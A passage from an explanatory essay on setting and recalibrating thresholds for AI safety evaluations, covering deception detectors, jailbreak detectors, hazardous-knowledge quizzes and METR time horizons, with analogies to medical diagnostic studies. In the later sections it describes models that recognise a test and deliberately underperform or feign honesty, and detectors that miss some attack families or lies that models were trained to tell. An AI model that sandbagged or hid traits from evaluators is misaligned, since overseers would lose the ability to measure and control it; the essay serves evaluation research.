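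Small samples of models are risky for the same reason. With seven models, Wang, Han and colleagues saw what looked like a trade-off between clearing safe records on R-Judge and avoiding harmful tasks on AgentHarm, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

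Even a reliable gap doesn't prove that a scale measures what its name suggests. "Needs attention" and "disappointing" were among the Petri scales that most strongly separated safe models from edited ones, but Gautam and colleagues describe both as distractors not intended for use. A tester who finds a gap should therefore run the same sham interventions and manipulation checks as one who doesn't.

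### A real property without a gap

If the switch worked and the test responds to it, the property can be real even when the scores of unaltered models are spread along the whole scale. Human height has no gap either, yet it is real and a tape can measure it. Cronbach and Meehl's account covers properties that a person either has or lacks, such as amnesia, as well as properties that everyone has to some degree, such as cheerfulness.

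Without a gap, the tester can't find the threshold in the scores and has to choose it by its consequences. A fairground sets the minimum height for a ride by the height at which the restraint will hold a child, plus some margin, rather than by looking for a dip in the distribution of children's heights. For a biology test, the equivalent is the score at which a model gives novices more help than the developer is willing to allow.

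Even when scores show no gap, harm may rise sharply at some point on the scale. A model that can guide a novice through nine of ten essential steps may be nearly useless for an attack, while one that can guide them through all ten is dangerous. Uplift trials or tests of the hardest step could find that point, but a histogram of scores could not. If harm also rises smoothly, the developer has to decide how much harm is acceptable and admit that two models with almost the same score may get different verdicts.

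Switched models are still useful here because they show whether the score rises with the property and by how much, which the tester needs to know before connecting scores to harm. But if strongly switched on-cases and off-cases score alike, the comparison with height doesn't help, and the tester has to go back to the seven explanations.

The main theories of validity don't require a gap. *The concept of validity*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, defines a test as valid if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Switches are well suited to testing the causal condition, because the tester changes the attribute and watches the score. But in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) doubts that researchers can yet show that broad abilities such as reasoning exist inside language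 models, because research has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours.

Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's approach, in which a property gets its meaning from its relations with other properties, so the evidence for it is a pattern of correlations. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) applies this check to Chiron, a model that infers people's psychological traits from their posts, essays or survey answers. Across 150 relationships between traits, the correlations among Chiron's scores closely matched those in published studies (r of about 0.81). Such a match can support a measure even if every trait varies smoothly. Nobody has a comparable set of established relationships for deception in language models.

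### Properties that no intervention can move

Some researchers would object that a property isn't well defined until somebody can say how to change it. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* describes a rule of this kind, under which a variable's effect on an outcome is suitable for study only if there are well-defined interventions on that variable. By this standard, a tester who has never managed to switch deceptiveness on or off isn't ready to set a threshold for it.

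The same argument appears in research on obesity. People can reach the same body mass index by different methods, and those methods may affect their risk of death differently. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* quotes critics who conclude that studies of obesity and mortality can't support meaningful causal claims unless they specify the intervention. In response, the article argues that body mass index is only a crude proxy for obesity, and that difficulty in measuring the real factors doesn't affect whether their effect is well defined.

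Deception has a similar problem. A tester can produce it with an instruction, with fine-tuning, or by changing what a model believes about its grader. A detector that works on one kind may fail on another, as the Apollo probe did. Until testers know why, they can't treat "the score of a deceptive model" as a single quantity.

Still, the objection goes too far if it assumes that a property is undefined because no one knows how to change it. Astronomers can't change the mass of a star, but they know what its mass means. In Cronbach and Meehl's more moderate view, one failed prediction has several possible explanations, but a test developer who keeps getting negative results can't go on claiming to measure the property, because its definition is too loose to yield testable predictions.

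The objection is weak for hazardous biological knowledge, since filtering the training data changes both the knowledge and the scores. It is stronger for deception, where each intervention may be changing something different. Until that is settled, testers should name the property no more broadly than their interventions justify. For example, a threshold calibrated on instructed lies about trivia applies only to lies of that kind. A developer worried about deception more generally could set limits on particular acts, such as falsifying records, which are harmful whether or not they share an underlying property.

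## Applying the threshold to models nobody has altered

A tester who has calibrated a threshold on models with the target property deliberately switched on or off must then apply it to an ordinary model. Nobody has filtered this model's training data or trained it to lie, so it may know some virology but not all of it, or lie in some situations but not others. The calibration cases probably included few models that have the property only partly.

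### Spectrum bias

Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a diagnostic method on people who are clearly ill and people who are clearly well. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the patients in such studies tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which makes the sensitivity look too high, and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy", which makes the false positive rate look too low. In a clinic, doctors use the test on people with early disease or another illness that resembles it.

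The same article cites a review of 184 studies in which Lijmer and colleagues estimated the size of the error. They used the diagnostic odds ratio:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] / [false positive rate / (1 − false positive rate)]

Studies that recruited patients and controls separately gave diagnostic odds ratios three times as high as studies of ordinary clinic patients (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). A test that catches 80% of the ill people in a clinic and clears 80% of the others has a ratio of 16. Tripling that to 48 makes the test look about 87% accurate in both groups. A later analysis of 487 studies estimated the factor at 4.9 for comparisons of severe cases with healthy people, but only five studies had that design, and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37.

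Some tests seem unaffected by spectrum bias. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled studies of a test that detects the DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium. Dropping the four studies with separately recruited controls barely changed the overall result, but the interval for sensitivity in the remaining five ran from 59% to 92%, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed. Still, a test that detects the cause of a disease should be less prone to this bias than one that detects symptoms. By the same reasoning, a test that requires a model to produce a working cyberattack should be less prone to it than a quiz about hacking.

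Switched models are clear-cut cases by design. In the earlier worked example, off-cases averaged 0.35 and on-cases 0.55, with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.04, and a threshold of 0.45 misclassified 0.6% of each group. Suppose unaltered models without the property average 0.38 because they have picked up a little of the subject, those with it average 0.52, and both groups have a larger SD of 0.06. The same threshold would then misclassify 12% of each group.

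In medicine, according to *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, everyone suspected of having the disease should preferably get both the test and the reference test, whatever earlier tests showed. An AI developer could apply this remedy by running both the quick test and a slower, more trustworthy study, such as a trial with novices, on every model it considered releasing over a year or two. This would also show how common the property is among real candidates for release, which a tester can't learn from groups put together by hand.

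Running the slower study only on high-scoring models to save money would bring the bias back, because nobody would find out which low-scoring models were dangerous.

### Curated prompts and real users' prompts

Tests of jailbreak detectors give direct evidence of how badly a threshold can transfer. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get a model past its refusals. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each detector's threshold was set so that 5% of harmless prompts should exceed it, once using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and once using about 1,000 prompts that real users had typed into a chatbot. The false positive rate was then measured on 500 other prompts from real users. Each range in the table covers the four models.

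| Detector | What it examines | False positive rate, curated threshold | False positive rate, real-user threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | How the prompt's activations compare with those of 1,600 reference prompts | 11.6% to 27.2% | 3.2% to 5.4% |
| Linear probe | Activations, using a classifier trained on the same reference prompts | 12.4% to 19.8% | 2.8% to about 5% |
| HiddenDetect | Activations related to refusal | 2.6% to 9.8% | 3.6% to 7.2% |
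| Windowed perplexity | How unlikely the text is | 12.2% to 17.4% | 4.8% to 6.0% |

MTK's false positive rate stayed close to 5% on Dolly prompts held out from the calibration, so a tester who checked the threshold only on additional curated prompts would have seen no sign of a problem.

Chance doesn't explain the failure. With only 200 calibration prompts, an actual false positive rate of up to about 9% would be unsurprising, but most of the curated thresholds gave higher rates. MTK had a lower false positive rate when calibrated on equally small samples of real prompts than on Dolly, so the type of prompt mattered more than the number. For MTK and the linear probe, part of the cause may be that their reference prompts also included Dolly prompts. Thresholds set on one collection of real prompts transferred better to a second collection, though not exactly.

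Recalibrating on real prompts fixed the false alarms but led to more missed attacks. The linear probe's average detection rate, which varied by chat model, fell from 77–95% to 40–71%. The probe had detected more attacks with the curated threshold largely because that threshold was too low.

The averages also hide attacks that a detector misses almost completely. MTK ranked one family of attacks on Llama 3 well above harmless prompts, with an AUROC of 0.918, but caught only 0.2% of them at the recalibrated threshold. On Llama 2, it caught 11.4% of the same family at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Scores can bunch so tightly that a small error in the threshold makes the detector miss most of the attacks.

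These results concern prompts given to fairly old, small models, and the attackers didn't try to evade the detectors. They don't show how far a threshold would drift when classifying models rather than prompts. But recalibrating would be harder for models, because a tester can collect 1,000 real prompts in an afternoon, while nobody has 1,000 unaltered frontier models with known properties.

### Which way the threshold is likely to err

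Most published models known to have or lack the target property are small open models, because these take less compute to train. On a multiple-choice quiz, a threshold set with small models is probably too low for a frontier model, because larger models are better at ruling out implausible options. For example, Llama 3.3 70B scored higher on WMDP-Bio without seeing the questions than O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model did with them. A frontier model could therefore exceed the threshold without having any hazardous knowledge.

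It is less clear whether lie detectors do better or worse as models become more capable. Cooney and colleagues found that the detectors they tested did better on more capable models when the lies were prompted, but they also cite a study in which probes like Apollo's did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A tester can at least reset the threshold using honest replies from the frontier model, but the share of lies the detector catches would remain unknown.

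The threshold also depends on how the on-cases acquired the property. Fine-tuning tends to produce a strong trait and to give the model practice with the test format, and both raise the on-cases' scores. The threshold is then too high and misses models that picked up a weaker form of the property in ordinary training. In the worked example, if practice raised the on-cases' average from 0.50 to 0.55, ordinary models with the same knowledge would average 0.50. The threshold of 0.45 would miss about 11% of them instead of 0.6%, and the right midpoint would be 0.425.

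Unlearning causes the opposite error. It can push the off-cases' scores down to chance, which makes the midpoint too low and produces false alarms. If a tester uses fine-tuned on-cases and unlearned off-cases, the two errors may partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

For deception, missed cases are the greater worry. Detectors calibrated on lies that models were prompted to tell already lose much of their accuracy on lies that models were trained to tell. Cooney and colleagues point out that there are no real examples of highly capable misaligned models to test detectors on, and that it is hard to reproduce the pressure that training might put on a frontier model to hide a trait.

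When a model recognises that it is being tested, the tester will usually miss something. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a model that realises it is being tested for hacking and deliberately does badly. A deceptive model might also behave honestly during the test. Both models would score too low, and a threshold calibrated on small models that rarely noticed tests would not account for this. False alarms are also possible, because a model that thinks a scenario is fictional may misbehave more freely than it would in real use.

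Lowering the threshold would help with a model that hides only part of its ability, but not with one that can choose its score, since that model could stay below any threshold. The tester would then have to try to bring out the hidden ability by training the model, or make the test harder for it to recognise.

### Two thresholds instead of one

Barnett and Thiergart argue that an evaluation can establish that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. In one security test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. Other researchers then gave it better scaffolding (the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work), and it exploited 71% in a single attempt. A low score therefore needs more supporting evidence than a high one before anyone relies on it.

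The practical answer is to use two thresholds. The developer treats the capability as ruled out if the model scores below the lower threshold, and as present if it scores above the upper one. If the score falls in between, the developer needs more evidence. Google's alert thresholds, which lie below its critical capability levels, partly serve this purpose.

The costs of the possible mistakes determine where the two thresholds go. Let q be the probability that a model with a given score has the property. Clearing the model costs, on average, q times the cost of a miss. Treating it as dangerous costs (1 − q) times the cost of a false alarm. If a further study always gives the right answer, choosing it costs only the price of the study. The cheapest choices are then:

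clear the model if q < cost of a study / cost of a miss

treat it as dangerous if q > 1 − cost of a study / cost of a false alarm

The earlier example assumed that 5% of models have the property and that a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose also that a study costs a tenth as much as a false alarm. The developer should then clear a model if q is below 0.05% and treat it as dangerous if q is above 90%. With 19 harmless models for every dangerous one, these probabilities correspond to likelihood ratios of about 0.0095 and 171. Putting each ratio into the earlier formula for bell curves gives the two scores:

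lower threshold = 0.45 + 0.008 × ln(0.0095) ≈ 0.413

upper threshold = 0.45 + 0.008 × ln(171) ≈ 0.491

The factor of 0.008 is the SD squared divided by the difference between the means. For the unaltered models imagined above, with means of 0.38 and 0.52 and an SD of 0.06, it rises to about 0.026. The table shows what happens to 1,000 models of each kind when the tester sets the thresholds using the right curves.

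| Models | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Cleared | Sent for study | Treated as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched | 0.413 | 0.491 | 895 | 59 | 47 |
| Unaltered | 0.330 | 0.582 | 193 | 799 | 8 |

(The first row adds up to 1,001 because of rounding.)

The test settles nearly every case for switched models but leaves four out of five unaltered models undecided, so for unaltered models it is useful mainly for picking out those that don't need a study. A tester who applied the thresholds calibrated on switched models, 0.413 and 0.491, to the unaltered ones would clear about two of the 50 dangerous models, over 100 times as many as the calibration predicted, and would wrongly flag about 30 harmless ones.

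The middle range shrinks as studies become more burdensome, and it disappears when a study is almost as burdensome as a false alarm. If a laboratory trial would delay a release by months, a developer might reasonably prefer to add the safeguards straight away.

The lower threshold also depends heavily on the assumed curves. In the first row, only 0.03% of on-cases score below 0.413, and confirming a rate that low by counting would take about 10,000 on-cases. It would therefore be sensible to set the lower threshold well below the lowest on-case score, and to clear models only for the tools and access they had in the test.

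A single threshold is hard to apply when the estimate falls on it, as happened with Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which is AI progress at twice the earlier rate. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic said in an investor filing in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its investigation of Anthropic, read METR's public report and concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the report as heavily redacted and gives its estimate of the acceleration as a factor of two, exactly the threshold. If estimates in a middle range, say 1.5 to 2.5, required the developer to collect more evidence, Anthropic would already have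 begun doing so, and less would depend on whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1.

### When to recalibrate

A change to the test itself is the clearest reason to recalibrate. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes about half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved to different testing software. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. With a threshold of three hours, the same GPT-5 model would have been below the threshold on the old version of the test and above it on the new one.

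Multiplying the old threshold by a conversion factor wouldn't have solved this, because some estimates rose and others fell. The tester has to run the calibration cases again. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available, so a developer should keep the weights of its on-cases and off-cases.

The time horizon scale is imprecise even when the tasks stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a claim about the speed of progress is better supported than a fixed limit in hours.

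Testers also need to recalibrate when tools or elicitation improve. After a jump like GPT-4 Turbo's from 5% to 71%, the old threshold applies to models with the old scaffolding. Testers should give the new scaffolding to both the on-cases and the off-cases, since it may raise both groups' scores. They should also retest any still available models that the old threshold cleared.

Recalibration isn't enough once the best models approach the top of the scale. In March 2026, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR's tasks were nearly saturated. If the lower threshold were 16 hours, the best estimate would be below it, but the interval would extend to about four times the threshold. Anthropic had a similar problem, according to the LessWrong post *We're actually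 running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026). Opus 4.6 had maxed out the tests the company used to rule out a higher danger level for earlier models, so the decision rested on a survey of 16 of its researchers.

Harder tests are expensive. The post estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. It also predicts that by mid-2027, if progress continues at the same rate, no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will rule out dangerous capabilities in a frontier model. Developers could then no longer use the lower threshold to clear any frontier model, and would need trials, outside auditors or some other source of evidence.

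METR's own November update supports this. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes work that a computer can't mark. One task, according to Newsroom America, was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Because such scores need expert judges, recalibrating means asking the judges to mark the old cases again alongside the new ones, in case their standards have changed.

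The speed of progress also limits how long a calibration can last. If a capability grows steadily, then

time to cross the middle range = doubling time × log₂(upper threshold / lower threshold)

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR estimated that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the frontier would cross a range from 10 to 20 hours in about four months, and one from 10 to 40 hours in about eight and a half. The laboratory work in Hong and colleagues' trial of novices took eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis. A developer who plans to investigate models in the middle range needs to make that range wide enough for the study to finish before the frontier crosses it, and to test new models at intervals shorter than the crossing time.

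Barnett and Thiergart warn that even this may fail, because a dangerous ability could appear at the same time as the milder one meant to give warning. A new training method or an unexpected jump in scores should therefore prompt immediate recalibration, regardless of the schedule.
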